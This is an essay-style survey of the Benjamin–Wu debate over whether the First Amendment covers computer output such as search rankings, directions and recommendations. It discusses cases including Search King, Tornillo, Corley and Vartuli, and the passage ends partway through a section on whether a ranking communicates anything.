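# Stuart Minor Benjamin and Tim Wu on whether computer output is speech under the First Amendment

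## The legal question and how the exchange began

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids the government to abridge "the freedom of speech, or of the press." Computer programs communicate with people when they rank web pages, read out driving directions, recommend books and, more recently, write essays on request. In the early 2000s, a company that disliked its place in Google's rankings sued, and whether the First Amendment covers such output became a practical question in American courts. In 2013 two law professors, Stuart Minor Benjamin of Duke University and Tim Wu of Columbia University, gave opposite answers in the same issue of the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*.

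The answer matters because American judges review laws that restrict speech more strictly than most other laws. Most laws that regulate a business easily survive a challenge because the judge asks only whether the legislature could have had a rational reason for them. When a law restricts speech, the government usually has to show that it is pursuing an important aim (for some laws, a compelling one) and that the law restricts little more speech than the aim requires. Lawyers call these tests heightened scrutiny, and many laws fail them.

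A federal law forbidding a search engine to list its own shopping pages above a competitor's would be ordinary economic regulation if a ranking is just a service, but if a ranking is speech, the law would resemble an order telling a newspaper what to put on its front page. Privacy rules about what a social network's software may reveal and consumer rules about labeling paid results could face the same problem. Margot Kaminski, who reviewed Benjamin's article for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work, wrote that if the First Amendment covers algorithmic communication, regulators "will have a more difficult time governing it."

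"Covers" has a technical meaning here. *Coverage* is whether the First Amendment applies to an activity at all, so that a court must test the law that regulates it. People make contracts with words, but someone who breaks one cannot use the First Amendment as a defense. *Protection* is whether the law regulating a covered activity fails the court's test. In 2011, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. In *Machine Speech* (2013), Wu takes this distinction from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. Wu and Benjamin disagree about coverage.

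### What the Supreme Court had said about speech

People communicate in many ways besides words, so courts need a way to decide which of them count as speech. The Supreme Court's best-known test comes from *Spence v. Washington* (1974). Under that test, conduct is speech if the person means to convey a particular message and the people who see it would very probably understand it. In *Spence*, the state prosecuted a college student who had protested the Vietnam War by hanging an American flag upside down with a peace symbol on it in black tape. The Court held that the display met both conditions and was protected speech.

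The test works fairly well for flags, but it is too broad as a general definition of speech. Wu cites an example from the legal scholar Robert Post. Someone who spray-paints a political slogan on a city bus meets both conditions, but no American court would treat the vandalism charge as a First Amendment question. So judges rely on earlier decisions at least as much as on the test, and Benjamin and Wu both build on four of those decisions.

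In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had attacked. The justices held that choosing what goes into a newspaper is an exercise of editorial judgment, which the state may not take over even for the sake of fairness. *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) applied the idea to cable television. Cable companies mostly transmit programs that other people make, but the Court counted them as speakers because they choose which stations to offer. Although the First Amendment covered those choices, the Court eventually upheld the law the companies had challenged, which required them to carry local broadcast stations, partly because a cable operator could cut a rival off from its subscribers' homes.

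In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), by contrast, the Court rejected a First Amendment challenge to a law withholding federal money from law schools that restricted military recruiters. Some schools had done so to protest the "don't ask, don't tell" policy on gay service members. The Court held that the law regulated the schools' conduct rather than their speech. It reasoned that a school does not speak when it hosts a job interview, and that students were unlikely to mistake the military's views for the school's.

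The last of the four is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which concerned video games. The Court held that video games are speech because they communicate ideas through plot, characters, dialogue and music, and through the player's interaction with the game's world. In 1982, a federal court in New York had instead compared a video game to pinball, chess and baseball, and found that the First Amendment did not cover it. Because video games are computer programs, *Brown* settled that some of what programs put on a screen is speech, but it did not decide how much.

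None of these decisions neatly fits a page of search results. Like an editor, Google puts material in order, but the material is other people's web pages, most of which nobody at Google has read.

### Search King and the paper for Google

Google used to give every web page a score for importance, called PageRank, which it calculated mainly from links. A link to a page counted as a vote for it, and votes from important pages counted for more. According to Samson, in *Search King, Inc. v. Google Technology, Inc*, the Oklahoma web company Search King raised its clients' rankings by placing their advertisements and links on sites that Google ranked highly. In late summer 2002, Search King's own score fell overnight from 8 to 4 on Google's ten-point scale. Grimmelmann (2009) explains in *The Google Dilemma* that this was a disaster for the florists and car salesmen among its clients, because customers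 who search for a florist rarely look past the first page or so. Google maintained that selling placement in this way undermined the integrity of its rankings. Search King sued Google for interfering with its contracts.

In January 2003 the federal court in Oklahoma refused to order Google to restore the old score. The judge wrote that a PageRank is an opinion about the significance of a web site, and that other search engines rate sites differently. Nobody could prove such an opinion false, so the First Amendment protected it. Search King's claim required a wrongful act, and an act protected by the First Amendment could not be one. The court dismissed the suit that May on the same reasoning, as Pinsent Masons' *Google wins search rankings case* reported.

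Observers found this a little strange even then. Princeton CITP's *No Injunction for SearchKing* remarked that a computer algorithm had generated these supposed opinions automatically, so they did not directly reflect any person's judgment. Search King's lawyer pointed out that Google held a patent on PageRank, and asked how anyone could "invent" an opinion. *No Injunction for SearchKing* replied that people can reach an opinion by an objective procedure, which seems right. Google's own statements also weakened the case for treating its rankings as opinions. When users complained in 2004 that an antisemitic site came first in searches for the word "jew," the company answered that its employees' beliefs and preferences did not determine the results. Grimmelmann thought this could not be quite true, since programmers had chosen every criterion the software applied.

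*Search King* carries little weight as precedent. The court never published the opinion, and Wu later argued that the judge should have dismissed the claim on ordinary tort grounds without reaching the constitutional question. Still, other courts ruled similarly. In 2007 a federal court in Delaware refused to make Google and Microsoft list a plaintiff's site prominently, and compared them to newspapers that decline to print something.

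By 2012 Google faced a bigger accusation that it ranked its own specialized pages above those of competitors such as the review site Yelp. It commissioned a paper from Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar at UCLA, and Donald Falk, a partner at the law firm Mayer Brown. Volokh and Falk (2012) argued in *Google First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results* that Google would be within its rights even if the accusation were true.

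Volokh and Falk started from *Tornillo*. They argued that a search engine company decides which pages to include and which to put first, much as an editor picks stories from the wire services or a guidebook writer picks restaurants. The company does not write the pages it links to, but in 1995 the Supreme Court had held that a parade organizer speaks by choosing among floats that others build. Volokh and Falk did not think that using software changed this. No staff could sort billions of pages by hand, so engineers decide in advance what makes a page useful (links from other sites, for instance) and write a program that applies their decision. They added that the First Amendment also serves readers, and that automation makes the results more valuable to readers.

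Volokh and Falk then turned to antitrust law. They wrote that the government may stop a newspaper from forcing advertisers to boycott a rival radio station, but may not tell the paper what to print, even if its local monopoly is secure. They also argued that *Turner* did not help Google's critics, because a household in 1994 usually had only one cable company, while anyone unhappy with Google could switch to Bing with a click. Their argument is advocacy, and its conclusion is correspondingly broad. If they were right, competition authorities could not order Google to rank its rivals higher.

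### Wu's op-ed and the replies

Wu, known for coining the phrase "network neutrality," took the other side that June in a *New York Times* op-ed. He admitted that Google, like Socrates and the advice columnist Ann Landers, answers questions. But he wrote, in a line quoted in Rottman's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Speech?* (2012), that Socrates "was a man who died for his views," while computer programs are "utilitarian instruments meant to serve us." A programmer has the right to write almost any program, but Wu did not think the program therefore inherits the programmer's rights. Boing Boing's *Counterpoint* (2012) highlighted his comparison of programs to Frankenstein's monster, who could walk and talk but could not vote in the doctor's place.

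Wu worried that treating computer output as speech would weaken regulation. Antitrust and consumer protection officials were already looking at claims that Google hindered competitors and blurred the line between advertisements and results, and Facebook's computers might be sharing users' private information widely. If such computerized decisions are speech, judges have to consider whether laws against them are censorship. The First Amendment would then become "a formidable anti-regulatory tool," in words that Slashdot's *Free Speech For Computers?* (2012) reproduced. Wu credited Google with never having formally claimed a constitutional right to ignore privacy or antitrust law. That was accurate, but Google had by then paid for a paper that claimed something close to such a right for antitrust.

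Wu also proposed a rule that automated choices should not get the full protection of the First Amendment, and often should not count as speech at all. He considered the matter different when a human makes "a specific choice about specific content" (quoted in Blackman, 2012, *Should Computers Receive First-Amendment Protections?*).

By Samson's account, Google conceded in *Search King* that it had deliberately pushed the score below what its normal algorithm would have produced. So the case widely cited as holding that automated rankings are speech was in fact about people at Google singling out one company. The court's reasoning, however, applied to PageRanks in general. Wu's rule would have distinguished the deliberate demotion from Google's ordinary automated rankings, and might well have left Search King no better off.

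Most of the replies, which came within days, argued that the speech belongs to the people behind the program. Paul Alan Levy of the consumer group Public Citizen titled his "It's Not Computers Whose Speech is Protected -- It's Their Owners," and the PRIVACY Forum passed the title on to its mailing list in *Cato / Public Citizen* (2012). Julian Sanchez, writing for the Cato Institute, said that computers do not really decide anything, because they execute algorithms that embody their programmers' decisions. Computers also carry out the choices of the teams who make films and video games, he argued, and a government that regulated "just" the computer would be restricting those people. Rottman, a lobbyist for the American Civil Liberties Union, likewise held that automated speech reflects human judgment. Timothy B. Lee, in an Ars Technica article that MacSurfer relayed, teased the *Times* for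 its courage in running a piece whose argument would leave much of the paper's own website without First Amendment protection, including its stock tickers and its automatic list of most e-mailed articles. Volokh, whose paper with Falk had already made the argument about engineers' judgments, also wrote a reply, which Salam (2012) recommended in *Eugene Volokh vs. Tim Wu on Algorithms and Free Speech*.

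On this point the critics answered Wu's rhetoric well, since nobody was asking for rights on behalf of a machine, but they had less to say about his worry about regulation. Levy did address it, pointing out that some speech, such as an agreement to fix prices, has no constitutional protection anyway. He thought antitrust law might apply to Google's results whether or not a computer produced them. A second post from the ACLU agreed, and complained that antitrust was Wu's only example of oversight that might be lost. That is not quite right, because Wu also wrote about Facebook and private information.

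Bruce Boyden, a law professor at Marquette University, objected that both sides had framed the question too simply. The second ACLU post contains one reason to agree. Its author felt that Wu's critics were understating how much harder output becomes to predict as programs grow more complex. If a result surprises the engineers who wrote the program, calling it their speech requires further argument. Sanchez had recognized the extreme case, in which an artificial intelligence really does speak for itself, but left it for another day.

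Law review articles published in 2013 set out the legal arguments for both positions more fully. Benjamin (2013), in *Algorithms and Speech*, argued that under the Supreme Court's decisions, output that carries a message is speech, and that any principled exception for algorithms would require major changes in the law. Wu, who had earlier relied on the difference between human and automated choices, now accepted that a program can carry its author's ideas, as a video game does, but argued that functional output is not speech.

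## Wu's argument that functional output is not speech

A modern car alarm is a computer program. It monitors shock and motion sensors, decides when someone may be breaking in, and sends a message that everybody within earshot understands. Under the *Spence* test, it would count as speech. Wu begins *Machine Speech* with this example because he thinks the usual case for covering computer output overlooks function. His argument has four premises:

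1. The First Amendment cannot sensibly cover every communication.
2. Courts already decline to treat *conduits* as speakers. A conduit carries or processes other people's messages without selecting them or identifying with them, as a telephone company does.
3. Courts also decline to treat *communicative tools* as speech. A communicative tool performs a task for its user instead of expressing ideas, as a navigational chart does.
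4. Much of what software communicates comes from a conduit or is a communicative tool.

Wu concludes that the First Amendment usually does not cover functional output. He calls the courts' treatment of conduits and tools a "de facto functionality doctrine" because judges have rarely stated it as a rule. He contrasts conduits and tools with *speech products*, such as newspapers, blog posts and video games, which carry their makers' ideas or have been consciously curated by them.

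### Why a message is not enough

Wu takes the definition for his first premise from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who treated communication as any transfer of information from a sender to a receiver. Stoplights, dirty looks and honking horns all communicate in this sense, and so do contracts and criminal conspiracies. If all communication were speech, every contract dispute could become a constitutional case, and judges could use the First Amendment to strike down economic laws they disliked. American lawyers associate that danger with *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Most lawyers now consider the decision a serious mistake.

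Whitney (2018), in *Search Engines, Social Media, and the Editorial Analogy*, reaches a similar conclusion using the example of a grocery store. Managers put the pharmacy at the back, certain brands at eye level and candy near the checkout. These choices convey a lot of information to shoppers, but few people would say the store is therefore a publisher.

The premise seems right, though the car alarm example proves less than it appears to. Even if the First Amendment covered alarms, a city's limit on how long they may sound would easily survive, because it would be unrelated to what an alarm communicates. Wu conflates coverage with protection when he objects to a standard that "grants Constitutional protection to an electronic annoyance device." He gives a better answer elsewhere in the article, that it would be intolerable for judges to have to apply First Amendment tests in every contract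 and conspiracy case.

The alarm example also doesn't explain why some communications are not speech. Wu accepts that computers have no speech rights of their own, and compares them to Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners had trained him to say things like "I love you." When their city demanded that they buy a business license, they argued that this violated the cat's freedom of speech. A federal appeals court refused to hear the claim, and added that Blackie could speak for himself. But a program's author may be speaking through the program, as a novelist speaks through a book, even though the machine is not a person. Wu therefore still needs a way to tell when an author is doing so.

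### Conduits and communicative tools

Conduits are the easier half of Wu's answer. Ernest Hemingway may have written *The Sun Also Rises* on a Royal typewriter, but nobody thinks the Royal Typewriter Company was speaking. Wu treats Federal Express and the telephone companies the same way. A conduit usually makes no specific choices about content, does not know what it is handling, and does not present itself as the publisher. The law often does not hold it responsible for the content. Wu can cite Supreme Court reasoning for support. In *Turner*, the justices stressed that cable operators choose their channels, and in *FAIR* they stressed the law schools' distance from the recruiters' message.

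Communicative tools are a harder case. Wu connects them with what philosophers of language call speech acts, utterances that do something instead of only describing it. Someone who says "I accept" to an offer makes a binding contract. In an example Wu takes from the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, someone who says "kill" to a trained attack dog launches an attack. Courts enforce contracts and punish criminal solicitation without asking whether the First Amendment permits it.

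Wu's main examples are navigational charts, for which he cites four decisions from the 1980s in lawsuits over allegedly defective charts. According to his own footnotes, three of the courts did not analyze the First Amendment. The fourth, in *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), declined to consider it because nobody had raised the argument in the lower court. Judges normally decide only the questions the parties raise, so their silence is weak evidence that they thought charts were outside the First Amendment.

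Wu's reply is that the courts' silence is the pattern he is describing. He admits that courts have not been explicit, and thinks they avoid applying the First Amendment to functional communications because they fear the consequences. This is fairly persuasive for contracts, which courts have enforced for centuries with hardly anyone objecting on free speech grounds. It is much less persuasive for a handful of chart cases, in one of which such an objection was raised too late.

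Even the contract cases have other possible explanations. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), which concerned a newspaper's broken promise to a source, the Supreme Court relied on the fact that the law of promises applies to everyone, not on the idea that a promise is a tool. Wu finds the Court's reasoning unsatisfactory. He also acknowledges that it can be hard to tell whether judges have left a law alone because it regulates something other than speech or because they do not think it burdens speech.

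The only passage that actually describes charts as tools comes from *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which a federal appeals court compared an aeronautical chart to a compass and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be similar. This is Wu's best quotation about tools, but the case was about a reference book on mushrooms, whose readers had become seriously ill after relying on it. The court refused to hold the publisher liable, partly because of the First Amendment, and mentioned charts only to explain how they differed from the book. People use a mushroom guide for a practical purpose, to find out what they can safely eat, so *Winter* also shows a court protecting information that people use as a tool.

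### The car engine

Wu models his distinction between function and expression on intellectual property law. A car engine could pass for an elaborate metal sculpture, which copyright, trademark law or a design patent could protect. Courts refuse to protect the engine in these ways because its designer made it to power a car. This stops companies from using one body of law to get what another would deny them. For example, an ordinary patent on a useful invention expires, but a trademark can last forever, so a company that could trademark a useful feature might keep competitors from ever copying it.

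Wu thinks lawyers face the same temptation in First Amendment cases. A company that dislikes a safety rule or consumer law can argue that it restricts the company's speech, even when the company has no ideas it wants to express.

Wu concedes that courts have not defined function well. The Supreme Court calls a feature functional if it is essential to the article's use or purpose, which he says is circular. Judges sometimes rely on their own impressions. In a dispute about books with gilded page edges, Judge Richard Posner decided that the gold was functional partly because "children love gold." Wu prefers an approach from the copyright scholar Robert Denicola, who asks how the designer worked. An engineer trying to build the best possible engine has little room for art. Wu reasons that a programmer whose main aim is to help a user do something also has little room to express his own ideas.

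The analogy is helpful, but courts in intellectual property cases can often separate the useful parts of a thing from the decorative parts, and Wu does not carry this over. The publisher that could not claim gilded edges as a trademark could still hold copyright in the text. Wu mostly sorts whole communications into speech or tools, although many are both. A guidebook writer, for example, wants to direct tourists to the right church and also to tell them what to think of it.

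This line differs from the one in Wu's op-ed, which Julian Sanchez had criticized for the Cato Institute. Sanchez thought the op-ed's argument did not really depend on the difference between humans and computers, and asked how much a person would have to edit an automatically assembled news blog before it became speech. In *Machine Speech*, a video game villain can be part of its designer's speech even though a program decides when he fires his missile, while a contract that two people write by hand is not speech for First Amendment purposes. Wu still thinks automation matters, because a company can less easily claim that it knowingly chose selections made by an algorithm.

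### Alarms, directions, Twitter and recommendations

Wu classes the car alarm as a tool, along with antilock brakes, which vibrate the pedal to signal what they are doing. The sound of an alarm could still be part of protected speech in another context, such as a song.

Wu considers map software a harder case but reaches the same result. In *Rosenberg v. Harwood*, a woman sued Google, alleging that its walking directions had led her onto a freeway, where a car hit her. Google argued, among other things, that its directions were protected speech, but the court did not decide the point. Wu would reject Google's argument because the map was supposed to get her from one place to another, not to express ideas or influence how she saw the world. He says directions are much like commands.

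Wu does not mention *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000), which would have helped his argument. A company called AVCO sold a program named Recurrence, which gave customers signals throughout the day to buy and sell futures contracts for Swiss francs and Japanese yen. Federal law required commodity trading advisors to register with the government, and AVCO had not done so. The defendants argued that the signals were speech, and that nobody should need the government's permission to speak. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, rejected the argument. It explained a year later in *Universal v. Corley* (2001) that AVCO had told customers to follow the signals "with no second-guessing," and that instructions meant to be obeyed mechanically did not serve the values of the First Amendment, even though they were in words.

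*Vartuli* is probably the best support for Wu in the case law, since it concerns a program's output to its user, but it is narrow. The Second Circuit accepted that the same signals might well be speech for customers who treated them as advice and made up their own minds. A driver who turns whenever the phone says to turn is a bit like AVCO's ideal customer, but a pedestrian who compares three routes is using the map as information. In *Corley*, the court described *Vartuli* as a rare case and said that recipes and do-it-yourself instructions are speech. On that view, walking directions look more like a recipe than a command.

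Wu separates Twitter from its users. Users are speakers, whether they post news and opinions or nothing of importance. He cites a survey that classed 40.1% of tweets as "pointless babble." The company, in his view, is more like Royal. It limited tweets to 140 characters, but Wu regards that as a choice about how to help other people communicate. He adds that Twitter does not identify with what its users write, and that a federal statute bars courts from treating such companies as the speakers of their users' posts.

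The statute is weaker support than it may seem, because Congress's power to decide who is liable for a libel does not extend to deciding what the Constitution covers. Twitter also fits awkwardly in the same category as the telephone company. *Listeners' Choices Online* (2025), a more recent attempt to sort intermediaries by function, distinguishes between delivering a message to someone the speaker has chosen, hosting it for anyone who wants to look, and suggesting what people might want to read. A single company can do all three, and Wu's 2013 description of Twitter is mainly about hosting.

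Wu's argument about users was stronger. In 2012, a federal trial court held that clicking "like" on a Facebook page was not speech. Wu wrote that the ruling was clearly wrong and that a higher court should reverse it. An appeals court did so later in 2013.

Wu's last example is a program that makes recommendations. He starts with how the law treats people who give advice. A patient can sue a doctor for a careless diagnosis, and the First Amendment usually plays no part. If the doctor publishes the same mistake in a book, the First Amendment usually protects him. Wu explains the difference using a 1985 opinion by Justice Byron White, who distinguished between exercising judgment for a particular client and addressing the public at large.

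Recommendation programs can resemble either tools or speech. Some use only information the customer has already provided, and Wu thinks they do little more than remind her of what she wants. But he imagines another that recommends New York restaurants and reflects its programmer's snobbish disdain for "New American" cooking and love of French food. His rule of thumb is that a program is more of a tool the more it tells users about themselves, and more likely to be speech the more it presses the programmer's opinions on them.

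The rule works well for the two programs Wu describes, but it is hard to apply to Amazon's book recommendations, which are on his own list of examples. Amazon recommended books based on what other customers with similar purchases had bought. Such a list tells the user something about other people, and the programmer may have no opinion about any of the books. The rule is even harder to apply to programs that learn from data, because their makers may not have written down any standard for a good recommendation. Austin and Levy (2025), in *Speech Certainty*, wrote that none of the scholars who doubt that machine-learning output is speech had yet offered a workable way to draw the line. Wu anticipated some of this, and said that the boundary might be imperfect but courts have to draw one somewhere.

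### Laws that aim at censorship

Wu says a state could not forbid map programs from showing people the way to a protest, even if map directions are not speech. He calls motive "the trump card of First Amendment jurisprudence," and argues that when the government is trying to suppress a message, the First Amendment applies even to communications it would not otherwise cover.

He illustrates this with fire. A free speech defense will fail for an arsonist who says he burned down a rival's house to express hatred. But when the state prosecutes someone for burning a flag at a protest, judges consider the First Amendment at once, because they suspect that the state objects to the protester's views more than to the fire.

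The exception makes Wu's position much safer, but it depends on courts being able to recognize a bad motive. He relies on a 1996 article by Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, who argued that much of First Amendment law is an indirect way of finding out why the government acted. For instance, judges look harder at laws that single out particular content because they are more likely to be attempts at censorship. But judges do this only after deciding that the First Amendment covers the activity. If map directions are not covered, a state that gives an innocent-sounding reason for its rule may never face the questions that would expose a bad motive. Wu replies that courts can look for the same warning signs when they decide about coverage. They may be able to, but they would then be doing part of the First Amendment analysis to decide whether the First Amendment applies.

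### What courts did with computer code

Courts had already dealt with computer code that was both expressive and functional. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Federal rules treated the posting as an export and required a license, though he could export a printed book chapter containing code without one. The trial court took an approach close to Wu's, holding that the First Amendment did not protect the code because its function overshadowed whatever it expressed. The Sixth Circuit reversed, reasoning that programmers use source code to exchange ideas and that a functional capacity "should not preclude constitutional protection." It said judges should consider function later, when they decide whether the regulation is justified.

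*Universal v. Corley* is an example of that later step. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, and the film studios sued under a 1998 law against distributing such programs. The Second Circuit held that code can be speech, since programmers can read it and learn from it. But code, unlike a recipe, can also make a computer do something almost instantly. The court found that the law was aimed only at the program's ability to unlock DVDs, and compared the law to a ban on skeleton keys that happened to have slogans on them. It therefore applied a milder form of heightened scrutiny, and Corley lost.

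In both cases, the code's function affected how much protection it received, but the First Amendment still covered it. Healy, in *Functional Speech*, describes the result as watered-down scrutiny and doubts that one can separate what software does from what it communicates. *Corley* is also awkward for Wu because he feared that coverage would leave the government unable to regulate, yet the court upheld the government's law.

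Wu does not discuss either decision, but he has a good answer available. Both were about people who read code, while he is concerned with the output a program gives the person running it. The *Corley* court itself distinguished a programmer who communicates with other programmers, who can be speaking, from one who gives instructions to a computer, who never is, and one who communicates with users through a program, who is "not necessarily protected." The code cases therefore do not rule out his view of alarms and directions. They do show that judges could take function into account without denying coverage, and Wu never explains why they should not do the same for output.

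### Stevens and new exceptions

The Supreme Court had also recently made it harder to leave whole categories of speech unprotected. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a case about a federal law against selling videos of animal cruelty, the government proposed that courts decide whether a category of speech deserves protection by weighing its value against its harm to society. The justices rejected this test by eight votes to one. They said that the unprotected categories are those the law has historically left unprotected, such as obscenity, fraud and incitement, though there might be others that no court had yet identified. Bhagwat, in *When Speech Is Not “Speech”*, adds that the Court seems at the same time to have widened its idea of speech to include all kinds of communication and information sharing. If so, Wu's distinction between expressing ideas and supplying useful information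 is also harder to defend.

Wu does not mention *Stevens*, but a distinction he draws provides part of an answer. He separates formal exclusions such as obscenity, where the Court considers the speech worthless, from informal ones, where it finds that nobody is speaking. Everyone in *Stevens* agreed that the videos were speech, so the decision need not affect informal exclusions. A defender of Wu could add that his doctrine is not new, because courts were enforcing contracts and punishing perjury long before 1791, when the First Amendment took effect.

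History supports Wu's argument about contracts and orders to commit crimes. It gives him much less support on software that suggests a route or a book, because people have long published maps and book reviews, and there is no comparable tradition of treating these as something other than speech. For that kind of output, Wu has to show that the program's maker was never speaking, and Benjamin thinks Supreme Court precedent supports the opposite view.

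## Benjamin's argument that output carrying a message is speech

Benjamin asks what follows from accepting the Supreme Court's decisions as they stand, rather than offering his own theory of free speech. He concludes that the First Amendment covers most of the editing people do with algorithms. He reads the decisions as covering *substantive communication*: a message that one person can send and another can receive, and that a human speaker chose to send. Someone who edits through a program still sends such a message. To exclude algorithms, judges would have to draw an arbitrary line or adopt a principle that also excluded newspapers and other accepted speakers. Benjamin thinks covering algorithms is too small a step to justify remaking the law in this way.

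In an earlier article, Benjamin asked how hard it would be to expand the definition of speech to include the mere transmission of data, which ordinarily falls outside it. In the introduction to *Algorithms and Speech*, posted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy under the title *Prof. Stuart Benjamin on Algorithms and Speech*, he instead asks how hard it would be to narrow the definition to exclude something the Court's decisions would include. He admits that one could reject those decisions or read them narrowly, but sets that possibility aside.

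His conclusion is therefore conditional. A reader who thinks the Court has extended the First Amendment too far could accept every step and still want a different result. In her Jotwell review, Kaminski finds an unstated bias toward the status quo in this approach. She also explains that Benjamin takes it because he accepts the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that First Amendment law is incompletely theorized, meaning that judges agree on many results without agreeing on what free speech is for. That seems a fair reason to work from cases, especially for lower-court judges, who have to follow the Supreme Court whatever they think of its theory. Working from cases gives less guidance to the Supreme Court itself.

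### What the Court's decisions cover

According to Benjamin, whenever the Court has found that the First Amendment applies, the dispute has been over the "abridgement of substantive communication" (quoted in Duke Law Magazine's *AI and Speech*). Alone, this shows only that the Court has not applied the Amendment beyond substantive communication, and many messages could still fall outside it. So Benjamin also argues that the Court has never held that the First Amendment doesn't cover a message once someone has actually sent it and others can receive it.

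Kaminski points out that this is correct for current law but historically untrue. In 1915 the Court held that showing films was "a business pure and simple," and it did not bring films under the First Amendment until 1952, or commercial advertising until 1976. These reversals help Benjamin in one respect, since the Court ended up covering messages it had once left out.

Output can count as speech even if nobody could sum up its message as a whole, as with a newspaper's front page. But a speaker must choose to send something, and a listener must be able to recognize it as a message. Wu treats this as a restatement of the *Spence* test. He concedes that it accurately describes what the Supreme Court says, but thinks "it doesn't come close to describing what courts do."

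Benjamin's argument depends largely on what counts as a "substantive" message. If "somebody may be breaking into this car" is substantive, he has to accept that Wu's car alarm is speech. Otherwise, he needs a way to separate ideas from mere signals, which would start to resemble Wu's line between speech and tools. Accepting the alarm as speech may be less damaging to his argument, since a city could still limit the noise.

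### Editing through a program

Suppose a restaurant critic publishes a list of the ten places in town with the best reviews. She could go through the reviews herself or write a program to do it. It would be odd if the list stopped being speech because she used a program. Benjamin likewise argues that "inserting computers into the process does not eliminate the communication via that editing," provided that humans make the substantive editorial decisions.

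Benjamin kept to this position in *The First Amendment and Algorithms* (2020), a chapter for a Cambridge handbook. He argued that words or pictures that would be speech if a human produced them entirely are also speech if they come from an algorithm that humans created. He also made explicit that speech requires "substantive editing by a human being," whether or not anyone uses an algorithm.

The critic could have guessed roughly what would be on her list, but Google's engineers cannot do that for billions of searches. They choose what the program should look for, not the particular results, so Benjamin's argument works only if that general kind of choice is enough to make the results speech. *Hurley* (1995), the parade case that Volokh and Falk also relied on, gives him some support. The Court treated the parade as the organizers' speech even though they had been "rather lenient" about whom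 they let in. The comparison is imperfect because the organizers could see who was marching.

Benjamin suggests that the connection to a human speaker might become too weak if a program stopped being a tool and became an artificial intelligence. Kaminski notes that Bruce Boyden thinks that line is extremely hard to draw. Scholars still disagree about programs that learn from data. Austin and Levy argue that people speak only when they know what they are saying as they say it, which would exclude much of what such programs produce. An article described in Vanderbilt Law School's *Determining Free Speech Rules for AI Algorithms* sides with Benjamin, arguing that people build their choices and values into these systems at every stage of design and use.

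### What an exception would cost

Benjamin argues that anyone who wants to exclude algorithmic output from the First Amendment needs a reason that would not also exclude accepted forms of speech. Excluding output because it uses a program would also exclude most web pages and online articles and all video games, since they have automated components. Excluding it because a corporation produces it, or does so for money, would also exclude most newspapers. He thinks even a narrower exception, for search engines alone, would require "a radical revamping" of free speech law.

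Benjamin mentions Wu at this point in his introduction, but only to suggest that Wu may have reached a different answer partly because he worried about subjecting too much regulation to heightened scrutiny. That is probably true, but it does not answer Wu's argument. Wu's exception is based on function, which is not an arbitrary reason and has nothing to do with corporations or profit.

A reply to Wu follows from Benjamin's premises. Newspapers print many things people use, such as weather forecasts, television listings and recipes. If usefulness took a communication outside the First Amendment, their protection would be in doubt too. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about the sale of pharmacy records, the Supreme Court said that creating and disseminating information is speech, without requiring that the information express an opinion. Wu could answer that a newspaper's listings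 are part of a product its editors have consciously curated. But then protection would depend on the editors' selection rather than on the lack of a function, and Benjamin thinks search engine companies select as well.

Bracha (2014), in *The Folklore of Informationalism*, disputes the premise that current law settles the matter. He accepts that some recent Supreme Court decisions may support coverage of search results, but thinks the theory behind such coverage has no firm basis in doctrine. He also thinks courts could deny coverage by developing tools they already have. If so, the exception would disrupt existing law much less than Benjamin supposes. The two disagree partly about how literally to take broad statements like the one in *Sorrell*, which the justices made without search engines in mind.

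Benjamin concludes that covering algorithms is a small step, yet he expects "an enormous and growing amount of activity" to face heightened scrutiny as a result. He seems to mean that the step is small as a matter of law, since a court that already protects newspapers, cable operators and video games needs little new doctrine to protect a ranking. That is fair, but a small change in doctrine can have large effects on regulation, and Wu worried about those effects. How large they would be depends on how much computer output Benjamin's principle covers.

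### Benjamin's limits

Benjamin does not count the mere transmission of data as speech. An internet provider whose equipment passes along an email has not chosen to send the message in it. This is close to Wu's view of conduits, and the two would agree about telephone companies and couriers, but for different reasons. Benjamin asks whether the company has a message of its own, while Wu also asks whether it knows and stands behind what it is handling. A company that sorts other people's material without endorsing any of it, such as a search engine, can pass Benjamin's test and fail Wu's.

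Under the test, the First Amendment also does not cover an algorithm whose output carries no substantive message. For example, a program may select the route a packet of data takes through a network, but nobody is supposed to learn anything from that selection.

Benjamin then identifies two areas where he thinks the law is uncertain and where people who worry about the First Amendment's reach might limit it. One is editing that is neither obvious nor disclosed to the reader. If a social network dropped some posts from a feed that its users believed was complete, they would have no reason to think the company was telling them anything. Kaminski infers that some companies may have to indicate that they are editors. This could be awkward for a company that prefers to call its service neutral when someone sues over its content.

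The other uncertain area is laws that single out speakers without regulating what they say, such as a special tax on search companies. Precedent constrains Benjamin more here. Campbell (2016), in *Speech Facilitating Conduct*, gives a special tax on newspapers as an example of a rule that the First Amendment covers because it targets speech. The Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' ink and paper in 1983. But in 1991 it let Arkansas tax cable television while exempting newspapers, so singling out a medium is not always unconstitutional.

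Finally, general laws still apply to companies whose output is speech. Google, like a newspaper, has to pay taxes and obey labor law, and Benjamin says it must also obey most antitrust law. This separates him from Volokh and Falk, who argued that the First Amendment protects search results against antitrust law. It also answers part of Wu's worry about regulation, since officials could presumably still block a merger between search companies or punish them for fixing advertising prices. But as Kaminski summarizes Benjamin's view, the government may not ban or compel substantive communication, and an order to move a rival's pages up the list, the remedy Google's critics most wanted, looks like compulsion.

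### Whether a ranking says anything

Benjamin and Wu agree about what a search engine does but disagree about whether the company communicates anything by doing it. Benjamin argues that the engineers communicate their judgments about quality and usefulness to the user through the ranking. In his view, when the company puts a page first, it tells the user that this page is probably the one worth reading.

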